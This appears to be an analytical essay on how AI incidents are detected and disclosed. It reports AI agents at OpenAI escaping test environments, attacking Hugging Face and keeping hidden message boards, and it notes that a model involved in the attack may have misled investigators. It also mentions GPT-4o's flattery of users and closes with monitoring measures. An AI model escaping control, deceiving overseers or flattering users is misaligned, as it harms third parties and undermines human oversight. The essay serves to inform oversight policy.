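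The protests don't show how many people felt this way, because a small group can be loud. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the attachment, because only paying customers could choose the model by then. Even 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000 people. The users' attachment delayed the retirement by about six months but didn't prevent it.

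### Which incidents come to light

The public noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because anyone could see it. The agents' message boards at OpenAI were hidden inside the company, and it took weeks for the leaders responsible for security to understand their significance. In other words, the number of incidents that the public hears about depends on more than how agents behave:

reported incidents = runs × rate of misbehavior × share detected × share disclosed

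Suppose two laboratories each run 100,000 agents, and one in a thousand misbehaves. The first detects 90% of the incidents and discloses all of those, so it reports 90. The second detects 30% and discloses a third of those, so it reports 10. The reports make the first laboratory look nine times as dangerous, although both had 100 incidents and the first was more careful.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's complaint of November 16, 2026, which alleges that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the cases. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact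 from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified, though it may have missed other activity.

Developers also control much of the evidence about incidents that become public. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

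There are still good reasons to take the report seriously. OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data each time. The team says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text. But it also says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and cuts. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants outside investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

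The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go deeper by trying to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training, isolated its test environments more strictly, and began monitoring the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

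According to California's complaint, another agent escaped its test environment during training on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had become much better at detecting such behavior but was still slow to stop it. Better detection will raise the number of known incidents even if agents behave no worse.
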